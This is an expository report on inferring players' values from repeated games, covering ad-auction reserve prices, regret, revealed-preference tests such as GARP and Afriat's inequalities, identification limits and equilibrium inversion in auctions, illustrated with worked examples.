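# Inferring players' values from their actions in repeated games

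## The inference problem: what is observed and what is unknown

An observer has a record of what people, firms or programs did when they repeatedly faced each other in the same situation, and tries to infer what each of them wanted. Computer scientists call the general task inverse game theory. The standard case is the auction that a search engine company runs to sell advertising space. The company can see that an advertiser offered 40 cents for a click, but not whether the click is worth 45 cents or two dollars to that advertiser.

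Ad auctions, dating sites and markets for cloud computing record what their users do, but the platform's success depends on what the users privately want, as Nisan and Noti (2018) point out in *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games*. Yahoo! faced this problem in 2008, when its search auctions used a reserve price (a minimum price per click) of 10 cents on every keyword. Auction theory has a formula for the reserve price that earns the seller most, but using it requires the distribution of the bidders' values, which Yahoo! did not know. *Reserve Prices in Internet Advertising Auctions* (Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2009) describes how the company estimated this distribution from several weeks of bids on 461,648 keywords. Yahoo! simulated what bidders with various values would bid if they all played one particular equilibrium, then kept the values whose simulated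 bids resembled the real ones. The estimated ideal reserve price for the median keyword was 20 cents. Yahoo! moved most reserve prices about halfway to their estimated ideal, left 5% of the keywords unchanged for comparison, and gained an estimated 2.7% in revenue after correcting for changes in how often people searched.

Within that average, revenue fell by 2.2% on keywords with fewer than ten searches a day, and by 9.2% on keywords whose estimated ideal reserve price was under 20 cents. Ostrovsky and Schwarz speculate that advertisers don't spend much time tuning their bids on rarely searched keywords, in which case those bids are a poor guide to the advertisers' values. The company also knowingly ignored the fact that advertisers have a reason to bid differently if they realise that their current bids will set future reserve prices.

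Economists also want the values so they can measure how well a market works. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, cite a theoretical guarantee that if bidders learn reasonably well from experience, the type of auction that search engines use delivers at least 30% of the greatest total value it could have delivered. A real auction might do far better than this worst-case minimum, but nobody can work out how much better without knowing what the clicks were worth.

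### Stage games, repeated games and payoffs

Two petrol stations on opposite corners each post a price every morning. One morning's pricing is the *stage game*, which consists of the players, the actions open to each of them, and what each player gets from every combination of actions. The *repeated game* is the stage game played every morning, where each station can see all the earlier prices and let today's price depend on them. A strategy in the repeated game is therefore a rule for choosing each day's price based on the earlier prices, such as "match whatever the neighbour charged yesterday".

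A *payoff*, or utility, measures how much a player wants an outcome. For a petrol station, the obvious payoff is the day's profit, but the two differ if the owner dreads a feud with the neighbour. A *value* is a private number that determines a player's payoffs. An advertiser who values a click at 50 cents and pays 30 cents for it gets a payoff of 20 cents. Methods for inferring values generally assume that a player's value stays the same in every recorded round.

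A *best response* is the action or strategy that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. Suppose petrol costs the stations 1.50 a litre, prices come in whole cents, and drivers all go to the cheaper station. If the neighbour charges 1.70, the best response for that morning is 1.69. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Both stations charging 1.51 is a Nash equilibrium of the stage game, because a station would lose all its customers by raising its price and earn no profit by cutting it to 1.50.

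Repetition adds more equilibria. The two stations might both hold their price at 1.70 for years, each because it expects a price war tomorrow if it undercuts today. Whether that threat is enough depends on the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 for the weight that a player gives the next round relative to this one. At a discount factor of 0.9, a profit of 100 tomorrow counts for 90 today, and the same profit the day after counts for 81. Writing δ for the discount factor and u₀, u₁, u₂ and so on for the payoffs in successive rounds, the player's payoff from an endless repeated game is

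(1 − δ) × (u₀ + δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …).

The factor in front rescales the total to a single round, so earning 5 in every round is worth 5 overall. Ali (2011), in *Notes for Economics 200c*, interprets δ as reflecting either impatience or the chance of another round. A station owner with no impatience who sees a 10% chance each day that the business will end behaves like one with a discount factor of 0.9. A patient player is one whose discount factor is near 1.

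The values an observer infers from players' actions depend heavily on how patient the observer assumes the players are. An observer who saw both stations charge 1.70 for a year, and assumed the owners considered only the current day, would have to attribute unusual payoffs to them, perhaps a preference for selling less petrol. If the owners look ahead, an ordinary desire for profit explains the same prices.

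The last of these terms is *regret*: how much more per round the best single fixed action would have paid in hindsight, with the others' actions held as they were. Say that an advertiser kept changing her bid over a thousand auctions and earned 4 cents per auction on average. Had she bid 30 cents every time against the same rival bids, she would have earned 5 cents, and no other fixed bid would have done better. Her regret is 1 cent per auction. In symbols, for a player i who took action aᵢᵗ in round t while the others took a₋ᵢᵗ, over T rounds,

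regret = (1/T) × [ max over a of Σₜ uᵢ(a, a₋ᵢᵗ) − Σₜ uᵢ(aᵢᵗ, a₋ᵢᵗ) ].

Regret can be negative, because a player who switches actions at the right moments can beat every fixed action. Regret is also calculated by holding the other players' actions as they were, which can make the comparison unrealistic. In the petrol station example, a station appears to have missed a large profit by not charging 1.69 every day against its neighbour's recorded 1.70, although the neighbour would almost certainly have responded to that price. Nisan and Noti note that players who keep each other in line with threats may have high regret even when they are all doing well.

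### A game with one payoff hidden

This report compares the methods on a small game, Game 1 from a set of laboratory experiments that the economists Reinhard Selten and Thorsten Chmura published in 2008. It uses Nisan and Noti's version of the game. A row player chooses Up or Down while a column player chooses Left or Right, and groups of paid volunteers played for 200 rounds. One of the row player's payoffs is hidden and is written as x.

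| Row player | Column player | Payoff to the row player | Share of rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up | Left | x | 0.07 |
| Up | Right | 0 | 0.04 |
| Down | Left | 9 | 0.61 |
| Down | Right | 10 | 0.28 |

The shares come from one session. Adding them up shows that the row player chose Up in 11% of rounds and the column player chose Left in 68%. The task is to find x from the rest of the table.

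The table plausibly contains some information about x, since x affects which action is better. Against a column player who tosses a fair coin, Down yields 9.5 on average and Up yields half of x. If x is 12, Up yields 6 and Down is the best response, but if x is 20, Up yields 10 and is the best response. So a row player with a very large x should have chosen Up much more often than one with a small x. How much more often is hard to quantify and depends on what one assumes about how people choose.

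### Payoff changes that leave no trace in one-shot choices

Hiding only one payoff understates the difficulty of the problem. If all four of the row player's payoffs were unknown, we could not determine them from any record of best responses in the stage game, however long, because different payoffs can lead to identical choices.

Two kinds of change do no harm to best responses. One is to multiply all of a player's payoffs by the same positive constant. The other is to add an amount that depends only on what the opponents do. If u(a, b) is the payoff from playing a when the opponents play b, the changed payoff is

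u′(a, b) = k × u(a, b) + c(b), with k greater than 0.

In the proof, c(b) cancels for any two actions a and a* and any b: u′(a, b) − u′(a*, b) = k × [u(a, b) − u(a*, b)]. The equation still holds after averaging over the opponents' possible actions. Since k is positive, a has a higher expected payoff than a* under u′ exactly when it does under u.

For illustration, we set x to 12. We then double every payoff, add 5 whenever the column player chooses Left, and subtract 20 whenever they choose Right.

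| | Left, before | Right, before | Left, after | Right, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up | 12 | 0 | 29 | −20 |
| Down | 9 | 10 | 23 | 0 |

Up used to beat Down by 3 against Left and lose by 10 against Right. Those margins are now 6 and 20. In both versions, Up is the better choice when the column player plays Left more than 10 times in 13, and Down is better below that.

Doubling the payoffs only changes the units, but the added amounts can change what the row player wants the column player to do. Before the change, a row player who had settled on Down would slightly prefer the column player to go Right (10 against 9). Afterward, the same row player would much prefer Left (23 against 0). An observer who sees only one-shot best responses can't distinguish these two cases, and so can't tell which action the row player hopes the column player will take. That is often what the observer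 most wants to know, for instance when asking whether two firms would gain from an agreement. Repetition can help, since a patient player may give up something now to influence what the others do later.

Tewolde (2021), in *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets*, considers every rule that computes each new payoff from the old payoff in the same cell, and proves that only the changes above preserve best responses in all games. The same holds for Nash equilibria. In a particular game, other changes may also preserve best responses. If x were 5, Down would give a higher payoff than Up whatever the column player did, and x could drop to 2 or to −100 without altering any best response. An observer who doesn't know the payoffs must therefore expect at least the ambiguity Tewolde identifies, and possibly more.

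Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, note that a payoff table made up entirely of zeros is compatible with any equilibrium. A player who gets nothing from every outcome has no reason to prefer one action to another, so every action is a best response. Observing an equilibrium therefore cannot rule out the possibility that the players are indifferent to every outcome.

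### Pinning down the scale

Applied studies get past this ambiguity by using information from outside the record of play. In their work on the Selten and Chmura games, Nisan and Noti hide one payoff at a time and treat the others as known. In Game 1 this removes the ambiguity completely. Any multiplier k and any amounts added for Left and Right must leave the known payoffs of 0, 9 and 10 unchanged. The 0 for Up and Right forces the amount added for Right to be zero. The 10 for Down and Right then forces k to be 1, and the 9 for Down and Left forces the amount added for Left to be zero. Only the hidden payoff, x, is still unknown. Outside a laboratory, an observer seldom knows three payoffs out of four.

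In auctions, measuring payoffs in money also fixes their scale and zero point. Nekipelov and colleagues model an advertiser who has a private value per click and pays a price per click in the same currency, so the payoff from a click is the value minus the price. Doubling all the payoffs would make a 30-cent payment count as a 60-cent loss, which the model rules out. Losing the auction and paying nothing has a payoff of zero whatever the rivals bid, so the observer can't add amounts that depend on the rivals' bids either. The observer then has to infer only one number per bidder, the value per click. This approach assumes that bidders care only about expected profit in money, which seems reasonable for a large advertiser with thousands of keywords, but less so for someone bidding on a painting.

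Where neither known payoffs nor money is available, researchers sometimes pick a scale. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) tries to recover both the players' payoffs and how reliably they choose the better action. The two are hard to separate because a careless player with high stakes can behave exactly like a careful player with low stakes. The paper therefore treats the overall size of the payoff parameters as known and sets it to 1. If the true size is different, the method still recovers the relative importance of the things the player cares about, which is often enough.

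### One value or a set of values

Every method for this problem combines assumptions with data to reach conclusions, as Manski (2026) says all empirical work does in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*. The data are the record of play and whatever the observer knows about the rules. The most important assumption is about how players choose. The observer might assume that they play a Nash equilibrium, have low regret, or pick better actions more often than worse ones. Nekipelov and colleagues state that without some such assumption of rationality, the record implies nothing about values.

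The *identified set* contains all the values that remain possible under the assumptions, given unlimited data of the given kind. *Point identification* is the special case in which the set has exactly one member. In *Recent Developments in Partial Identification*, Kline and Tamer (2022) allow "an identified set" to include some values that a better argument would exclude, and call the smallest such set "sharp". Many economists just say "identified set" when they mean the sharp one.

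A single auction can illustrate both outcomes. Nisan and Noti consider a repeated first-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid, and suppose that the bidders reach an equilibrium where they know one another's values. The second-highest bidder bids their true value, say 6, and the winner bids just above 6. Under that assumption, the loser's value is point identified as 6. The winner would have made the same bid with a value of 10 or 50, so the identified set for the winner's value is everything from about 6 upwards. Observing more rounds would not shrink this set. Yahoo! had a similar difficulty in its own auctions and left the top bid out of its calculations because theory did not determine that bid.

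Unlike ordinary sampling error, this problem would remain even with unlimited data. In another 200 rounds of Game 1, the row player might choose Up in 9% of rounds or 13%, and more rounds would make that figure more precise. They would not reveal whether all the payoffs had been doubled. In practice the two problems can be hard to separate, as an example from Barbara and colleagues shows. Suppose that the column player always goes Left. If the row player always chooses Down, equilibrium implies only that Down pays at least as much as Up. If the row player chooses Up even once in a thousand rounds on average, equilibrium implies that Up and Down pay exactly the same, because an equilibrium player mixes only between equally good actions. The identified sets are very different, yet a hundred rounds of play will usually look the same in both cases. The difficulty is smaller if the observer assumes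 only approximate equilibrium, which allows for small mistakes.

Stronger assumptions narrow the set of possible values, sometimes to a single number, but they also make the inference less believable. Manski calls this the "law of decreasing credibility". In Game 1, x could be any number if we assume nothing about how the row player chose. If we assume instead that the row player never takes an action that would be a mistake in that round whatever the column player did, x must be at least 9, because Up would be such a mistake for any lower x and the row player chose Up in 11% of rounds. This assumption is fairly mild, but people in laboratories do get bored and press the wrong button. If that explains the 11%, x could still be below 9.

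## Revealed-preference tests: from consumer choice to games

*Revealed preference* is the idea that people who pick one option when they could have had another show that they prefer the one they picked. Paul Samuelson introduced the theory in 1938 to explain what consumers buy, and *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019) describes it as one of the most important concepts in economics. *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory* (Lehtinen, 2011) summarises Stanley Wong's reading of how Samuelson's aims changed. On this reading, Samuelson first wanted a theory of demand without unobservable quantities such as utility. By 1948 he was using purchases to map an individual's tastes, and by 1950 he wanted to know everything that utility theory implies about behaviour. The results below mostly serve the 1950 aim, by letting an observer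 check whether any preferences could have produced a record of choices.

### A consistency test for shoppers

A shopper who buys a basket of goods likes it at least as much as any other basket that cost the same or less, because she could have bought that one instead. If the other basket cost less, she must like her own strictly more, because she could have bought the cheaper one and something extra. The *generalized axiom of revealed preference* (GARP) requires these comparisons to be consistent. If her purchases reveal that she likes basket 1 at least as much as basket 2, basket 2 at least as much as basket 3, and so on, then her purchase of the last basket must not reveal that she strictly prefers it to basket 1.

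Two purchases are enough to pass or fail. In the table, the shopper's second week comes in two versions.

| | Price of bread | Price of milk | Basket bought | Its cost | Cost of the other week's basket |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Week 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 bread, 2 milk | 5 | 4 |
| Week 2, version A | 1 | 3 | 2 bread, 1 milk | 5 | 7 |
| Week 2, version B | 2 | 1 | 2 bread, 1 milk | 5 | 4 |

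In week 1 she bought the milky basket although the bready one was cheaper, so she prefers the milky one. Buying the bready basket in week 2 is consistent with this in Version A, where the milky basket would have cost 7 and she spent only 5. It is inconsistent in Version B, where the milky basket was the cheaper of the two. The example comes from Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference with optimal transport*, who point out that a trader could exploit her in Version B. Each week the trader sells her the basket she wants for 5 and buys the other for 4, so after two weeks the trader has the same stock and a profit of 2.

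Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that this kind of consistency is the only thing utility theory implies about such purchases. If a finite record satisfies GARP, some utility function explains all of it. The proof, which Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) set out in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, turns the problem into a search for two numbers per purchase: a utility uᵗ for basket xᵗ, and a positive number λᵗ for how much utility an extra unit of money would have brought at prices pᵗ. Writing pᵗ·x for the cost of basket x at those prices, the numbers must satisfy *Afriat's inequalities* for every pair of purchases s and t:

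uˢ ≤ uᵗ + λᵗ × (pᵗ·xˢ − pᵗ·xᵗ).

In words, basket s can be better than basket t by at most the value of the extra money s would have cost. In version A, the inequalities are u₂ ≤ u₁ − λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ + 2λ₂, which both hold when u₁ = λ₁ = λ₂ = 1 and u₂ = 0. In version B, they are u₂ ≤ u₁ − λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − λ₂. Adding these gives λ₁ + λ₂ ≤ 0, which is impossible because λ₁ and λ₂ are both positive.

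A computer can solve the inequalities quickly by linear programming. From a solution, an observer can construct a utility function that assigns any basket x the smallest value of uᵗ + λᵗ × (pᵗ·x − pᵗ·xᵗ) over all the purchases t. This function rises with every good, and no extra unit of a good adds more than the one before. So if the shopper's true utility lacked that second property, an observer could not detect this from any record of purchases at ordinary fixed prices.

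The particular numbers mean little, since Version A also fits u₁ = 100, u₂ = 0, λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 50. In every solution she likes the milky basket more, but how much more varies. Even the ordering depends on the assumption that she prefers more to less. Without it, as Dziewulski and colleagues note, a shopper who is indifferent to everything could have produced any record, just as a payoff table full of zeros fits any play.

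### How badly a record fails

Real shoppers make small mistakes, and a single mistake can make a shopper fail the test. Afriat's *critical cost efficiency index* measures how serious the failures are. For a given number e between 0 and 1, a purchase counts as evidence of a preference only over baskets that cost at most e times what the shopper spent, so a lower e leaves fewer comparisons. The index is the upper limit of the values of e at which no contradictions remain. In version B, each rejected basket cost 4 when the shopper spent 5. At any e above 0.8, both comparisons count and contradict each other. At 0.8, neither comparison is strict, so the contradiction disappears and the index is 0.8.

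Varian (1990), in *Goodness-of-Fit for Revealed Preference Tests*, interprets this as allowing the shopper to waste 20% of her income at each purchase. Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, similarly read the index as a measure of overspending, where the shopper could have reached the same utility for less.

A contradiction disappears as soon as one link in the circle breaks, so a circle with one near-tie barely lowers the index. Varian justifies this by arguing that passing up a slightly cheaper alternative is weak evidence of a preference. When the tie is exact, the index can equal 1 even though the data fail GARP, a defect that *Revealed Rationality* (2026) mentions. Suppose bread and milk both cost 1 in week 2, so that both baskets cost 3. Buying the basket with more bread still contradicts week 1, but any e below 1, however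 close, removes the week 2 comparison, so the index is 1.

Varian applied these ideas to 38 long-term patients at Central Islip State Hospital, who earned tokens for work and spent them on goods such as cigarettes, milk and admission to dances. Over seven weeks the experimenters halved and doubled the prices of groups of goods. Nine patients violated GARP, eight with an efficiency index between 0.91 and 0.99 and one with an index of 0.81. That is close to consistent behaviour, and the large price changes gave the patients real opportunities to violate GARP. If prices had stayed constant and incomes had risen every week, patients who spent everything could not have violated it.

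### Joint choices from changing menus

A single player's choice in a game is harder to interpret than a consumer's, because the outcome also depends on the other players. Sprumont (2000), in *On the testable implications of collective choice theories*, assumed that the observer sees the players' joint action for every possible menu, meaning every way of restricting each player's actions.

Suppose two manufacturers each fit their chargers with plug A or plug B. When a regulator limits one of them to a single plug, the other matches it. When both are free to choose, they sometimes both use A and sometimes both use B. Each manufacturer can be allowed A, B or both, so there are nine menus. With ten actions per player, there would be more than a million.

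Sprumont proved that the joint choices coincide with the Nash equilibria of some game, on every menu, if and only if they meet two conditions, which Lee (2011) restates in *The Testable Implications of Zero-sum Games*. *Persistence under contraction* means that if players choose a joint action from a large menu, they also choose it from any smaller menu that still contains it. When only one player has a choice, that player must also treat ties consistently and not start choosing something they previously rejected. *Persistence under expansion* means that if players choose a joint action from each of two menus, they also choose it when each player can use the actions from both. Equilibrium play has these properties because removing actions creates no new deviations, and any deviation in the combined menu was already possible in one of the two original menus.

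The test yields an incomplete ranking of joint actions for each player. Each plug manufacturer evidently prefers matching to not matching, given what the other does, but we can't tell from the record whether either would rather have both on A or both on B. Passing the test also doesn't establish that the two acted independently. Sprumont shows that when two players choose exactly one joint action from each menu, any record consistent with Nash equilibrium is also consistent with perfect cooperation under some other preferences. Cooperation here means choosing outcomes where neither player could be made better off without harming the other.

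An observer can still learn something useful from the ranking. Lee asks when an observer can rule out a *zero-sum* game, one where any gain for one player is an equal loss for the other, since outside such games the players might gain from cooperating. The plug manufacturers' game is not zero-sum. If it were, their payoffs would sum to zero in every cell of the table. But each manufacturer loses by switching away from a match, so their combined payoffs are higher across the two matches than across the two mismatches. Lee proves that zero-sum play adds just one condition to Sprumont's: if two joint actions are both equilibrium choices, swapping one player's part between them must give equilibrium choices too. Even in a laboratory, where the observer knows how much money each outcome pays, this test could reveal that the subjects care about beating each other rather than about their own earnings.

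Few observers see play on all menus. *The Empirical Implications of Rank in Bimatrix Games* (Barman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2018) allows the record to come from any collection of menus for two players. Barman and colleagues test whether some payoffs make every observed joint action a *strict* equilibrium, where each player would lose by switching. Strictness excludes the all-zero payoff table, which would make every joint action an equilibrium. They then ask how simple the fitted game can be. They add the two players' payoffs in each cell and take the *rank* of the resulting table. The rank is the smallest number of simple tables that add up to it, where each cell of a simple table is a number for its row multiplied by a number for its column.

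A zero-sum game has rank zero. One set of payoffs that fits the plug record gives each manufacturer 2 when both use A and 8 when both use B. In a mismatch, the one using A gets 7 and the other gets 1. The total payoffs are 4, 8, 8 and 16, which are products of 2s and 4s, so this game has rank one.

Some records fit only games whose rank is at least on the order of the square root of the number of actions, so an observer can sometimes rule out a simple game. Ruling one out requires either menus that partly overlap or, when the menus are nested, more than one equilibrium observed within the same menu. If the menus are all nested or disjoint, with one observation from each, a zero-sum game fits. If every observation comes from the same full menu, as in an ordinary repeated game, any record that passes the test fits a game of rank one, so watching the same game for longer can't show that the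 players' interests are related in a more complicated way.

Carvajal (2004), in *Testable Restrictions of Nash Equilibrium in Games with Continuous Domains*, found that when actions vary continuously, as prices do, data can refute Nash equilibrium in principle, but the restrictions are so weak that researchers should expect their data to satisfy them before looking. Lazzati, Quah and Shirai (2023) make more progress by assuming that each player's best response moves in a consistent direction as the others' actions rise. They develop a test for such games and extend it to inference and prediction.

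### Games with moves in sequence

Ray and Zhou (2000), in *Game Theory via Revealed Preferences*, study games in which players move one after another and see all earlier moves. The observer records where the players end up in the full game and in every smaller game made by removing some of the possible endings. The hypothesis is that the players reach a *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, in which their strategies form a Nash equilibrium from every point in the game onwards. This excludes threats that a player would not carry out.

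One of their examples has the same structure as a courtship example that Lehtinen borrows from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. Darcy decides whether to propose to Elizabeth, and if he does, she accepts or refuses. Suppose we could observe the following.

| Endings allowed | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| Silence, acceptance, refusal | Silence |
| Acceptance, refusal | Refusal |
| Silence, refusal | Silence |
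| Silence, acceptance | Acceptance |

If one person had made all these choices, the last three would imply circular preferences, but two players can make them without contradiction. Elizabeth prefers refusing to accepting, while Darcy prefers acceptance to silence and silence to refusal. He stays silent in the full game because he expects her to refuse.

Ray and Zhou prove that three conditions are necessary and sufficient. First, no player's choices between pairs of endings may form a cycle. Second, if the players start partway along the path they took in a game, they must reach the same ending. Third, a player who turned down a branch must turn it down again when choosing directly between the ending they reached and the ending that branch would have led to. Darcy would break the third condition if he stayed silent in the full game but proposed when refusal was the only possible answer.

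The output is again a ranking of endings for each player. *Observable implications of Nash and subgame-perfect behavior in extensive games* (Ray and Snyder, 2013) refined the test to distinguish subgame-perfect play, play that is only a Nash equilibrium, and play that is neither. These tests require knowing who moves when. Nishimura (2014) reports a result by Bossert and Sprumont that if an observer sees only the outcomes, and not the game's structure or the number of players, every pattern of choices fits backward reasoning in some game.

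### Whether choices can define payoffs

Some game theorists go further and treat payoffs as only a summary of choices. Ken Binmore, whom Lehtinen's paper mainly criticizes, writes that the payoff of action B is by definition larger than that of action A if the player chooses B when A is available. Lehtinen replies that this cannot work inside a game. If the players are in equilibrium, the observer never sees what they would have done elsewhere in the game. Players also choose only their own strategies, so they never choose among all the outcomes.

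Players' beliefs make it even harder to infer their preferences from their choices. In another of Lehtinen's examples, player 1 goes left or right and then player 2 picks the ending. The endings are worth 2 or 0 to player 1 on the left, and 3 or 0 on the right. Player 2 would pick the ending worth 2 on the left but the one worth 0 on the right. Player 1 expects this and so goes left. An observer who inferred from this move that player 1 prefers the ending worth 2 to the one worth 3 would have the preference backwards.

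Darcy's case shows how much an observer can learn by varying the menu. An observer who saw only the full game would see Darcy stay silent. The restricted versions show that he ranks acceptance above silence and silence above refusal, so the observer can deduce that he ranks acceptance above refusal, although he never had that choice. But this requires taking away Elizabeth's right to refuse, and Lehtinen would say that a proposal she can't refuse belongs to a different game. The deduction also depends on Darcy ranking silence between the two answers. If he preferred even a refusal to silence, he would propose in every version, and we would never learn which answer he hoped for. Ray and Zhou accept that choices in games, unlike those in the classical theory of individual choice, can't uniquely determine preferences.

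Barman and colleagues defend the revealed-preference approach on different grounds. They argue that economists have no access to people's payoffs, so payoffs are theoretical constructs with no independent empirical meaning. In their view, the only way to give a theory of games empirical content is to distinguish behaviour that some payoffs could explain from behaviour that none could.

I think Lehtinen is right that choices don't define payoffs, but this defence needs only the weaker claim that payoffs, together with an assumption about how people play, rule out some behaviour. Lehtinen accepts that experiments on games can provide reasonably reliable information about preferences if the researcher admits to making psychological assumptions. But the researcher can't use the same observations both to measure the payoffs and to test the assumption used to measure them. For example, if people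 give away money in an experiment, an observer who assumes equilibrium can work out how much they care about others, but can't then cite the good fit as evidence for equilibrium.

The claim that payoffs have no meaning beyond behaviour is harder to accept when the observer wants to use them to judge how well people are doing. For example, Darcy presumably knows which answer he hopes for, even if none of his choices would ever show it.

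### From tests to estimates

A revealed-preference test shows whether any preferences fit the observed actions, and usually yields an ordering. Estimating which numerical payoffs fit requires restricting the payoffs in advance. In *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (2025), Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues assume that each payoff is a known formula with unknown parameters, and search for parameters that minimise what the players could gain by deviating from their observed strategies. In an advertising auction, the only unknown parameter is the value per click.

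The two approaches also use different variation in the data. The tests by Sprumont and by Ray and Zhou need menus that change, but in a repeated game the menu stays the same while the opponents' actions change. In Game 1, the row player chooses between the outcomes Up-Left and Down-Left against Left, and between Up-Right and Down-Right against Right. No round offers a choice between outcomes in different columns, such as Up-Left and Down-Right, so the player's choices don't restrict how an ordering ranks outcomes in one column against those in the other.

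The row player's choices in Game 1 fail a test of this kind when it is applied round by round. The row player chose both Up and Down against Left, which is consistent only if the two actions have equal payoffs, so x would have to be 9. The row player also chose both against Right, but the known payoffs there are 0 and 10. Testing people who mix their actions, or who must act before seeing what the opponent does, requires a less strict criterion.

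Low regret is one such criterion, and its inequalities have the same form as a revealed-preference test with a tolerance. This comparison is the author's own. Let aₜ be the player's action in round t, and bₜ what the opponents did. The strict test is that, for every round t and every alternative action a,

u(a, bₜ) − u(aₜ, bₜ) ≤ 0.

The no-regret condition is that, for every alternative action a,

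(1/T) × Σₜ [u(a, bₜ) − u(aₜ, bₜ)] ≤ ε.

Both conditions require that the alternative did not beat the actual choice, and both are linear in the unknown payoffs, as Afriat's inequalities are linear in their own unknowns. The opponents' actions change what each option is worth from one round to the next, as prices do for a shopper. The tolerance ε corresponds to the share of income that a shopper may waste under Afriat's index. A record that passes the strict test has no positive regret, but many records with low regret fail the strict test, because averaging dilutes occasional mistakes. The row player lost 10 each time it chose Up against Right, but this happened in only 4% of rounds, so it adds 0.4 per round to the average loss.

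Averaging also connects the columns, since a gain against Left can now offset a loss against Right. This lets the observer use regret to learn something about the size of x, which an ordering could not reveal. But regret depends on the scale of the payoffs and doubles if they all double, whereas Afriat's index is a fraction of spending and has no units. A tolerance of 0.4 is therefore meaningful only once the observer has fixed the scale.

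How much an observer can infer about players' payoffs depends on how much of their behavior the observer knows. Lee and Stewart (2016) prove in *Identification of payoffs in repeated games* that, under a weak condition, players' best responses determine their payoffs except for scale and zero point, if the game repeats often enough and the players are patient enough. This assumes that the observer knows how each player would respond to every strategy of the others. Rasmusen (1992) shows in *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games* that equilibrium rules out almost nothing when the observer sees only a finite part of an infinitely repeated game.

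Lanier and colleagues show how a test can become an estimate. They measure a shopper's utility in money and subtract what she paid. Her waste each week is the difference between the best she could have done at that week's prices and what she achieved. They then look for the utility function that minimizes her total waste. In version B the minimum is 2, which equals the trader's profit. This standard is more demanding than regret because her choices are compared with the best basket for each week, not with a single basket bought every week. As the record grows, the utility function with the least waste approaches her true one, provided that her only mistake is to misperceive prices and that the prices she perceives have the same distribution as the real ones. This would be the case, for example, if she always acted on last week's prices and prices had no trend.

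## Assuming equilibrium and solving backwards for payoffs

A player in a game usually has to act on a guess about what the others will do. The classic way to infer payoffs assumes that these guesses are right on average. As Nekipelov and colleagues describe it, the observer estimates from the record how often the opponents take each action, then looks for payoffs that would make the player's behaviour a best response to those frequencies. Economists call this *inverting* the equilibrium because it assumes the players are in a Nash equilibrium.

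### Inverting Game 1

The row player in Game 1 chose both Up and Down, and an equilibrium player mixes only between equally good actions. Let p be the share of rounds in which the column player goes Left. Up then pays px on average, and Down pays 9p + 10(1 − p). Setting the two equal gives

x = 10/p − 1.

The column player went Left in 68% of rounds, so Nisan and Noti get an estimate of 10/0.68 − 1, or about 13.7.

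The observer has estimated the row player's payoff from the column player's frequencies. The row player's own 11% matters only because it shows that both actions occurred, and the estimate would still be 13.7 if the row player had chosen Up in 60% of rounds. If the row player had always chosen Down, equilibrium would imply only that x is at most 13.7. In equilibrium, a larger x goes with a column player who chooses Left less often, because otherwise the row player would stop mixing. This conflicts with the intuition that a row player with a larger x should choose Up more often. Models of noisy choice also use the row player's own frequencies to estimate x.

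The experimenters had set x to 10, and in that equilibrium the column player goes Left in 91% of rounds. Four column players made 800 choices in this session, and if those choices were independent draws, chance would rarely shift the estimate by more than about 0.7, which is too little to explain the gap. The method also can't detect that its assumption has failed, since every possible p corresponds to some x of at least 9.

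### Auctions where bids reveal values, and auctions where they don't

Inversion is easiest in the *Vickrey-Clarke-Groves* (VCG) auction, which charges each winner for the harm they cause the other bidders, as measured by those bidders' own bids. With a single item for sale, the price is the second-highest bid. A bidder's own bid affects what they win but not what they pay for it, so bidding one's true value is the best strategy whatever the others do. The observer can therefore take the bid as the value, without estimating the opponents' behaviour. Since people's bids fluctuate, Nisan and Noti use each bidder's average bid.

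In a first-price auction, by contrast, the answer depends on what the bidders know. If they know one another's values, a winning bid of 6 shows only that the winner's value is at least about 6, as explained earlier. Now suppose that the bidders don't know one another's values. Let G(b) be the probability that the highest rival bid is below b, and g(b) the rate at which this probability rises with b. A bidder with value v who bids b earns (v − b) × G(b) on average. At the best bid, the benefit of winning slightly more often equals the cost of paying slightly more, which gives

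v = b + G(b)/g(b).

If the highest rival bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10, a bid of 6 implies a value of exactly 12. The bid is the same in both cases, and only the assumption about the bidders' information has changed.

### The auctions that search engines use

Search engines have commonly used the *generalized second-price* (GSP) auction. In its simplest form, the highest bidder gets the top position on the page, the next-highest bidder gets the position below, and so on. For each click, an advertiser pays the bid of the advertiser immediately below.

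| Advertiser | Bid per click (cents) | Clicks per hour | Price per click (cents) | Cost per hour (cents) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 60 | 100 | 40 | 4,000 |
| B | 40 | 60 | 20 | 1,200 |
| C | 20 | 0 | none | 0 |

Bidding one's true value is not always best here. If a click is worth 70 cents to B, B earns 60 × 50 = 3,000 cents an hour. If B bid 70 truthfully, it would win the top position at 60 cents a click but earn only 1,000 cents an hour.

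Assuming an ordinary Nash equilibrium shows only that B's value is between 20 and 120 cents. If it were above 120, B would gain by outbidding A and paying 60 cents a click for the top position. If it were below 20, B would prefer to have no position.

*Position Auctions* (Varian, 2005) narrows this down with a stricter condition, *symmetric* Nash equilibrium. Each advertiser must prefer their own position to taking any other position at the price its current occupant pays. B could then get the top position for 40 cents a click instead of 60. Moving up would bring 40 more clicks an hour and cost 2,800 cents more, or 70 cents per extra click. B stayed put, so B's value is between 20 and 70 cents a click. A did pay for those extra clicks, so A's value is at least 70 cents.

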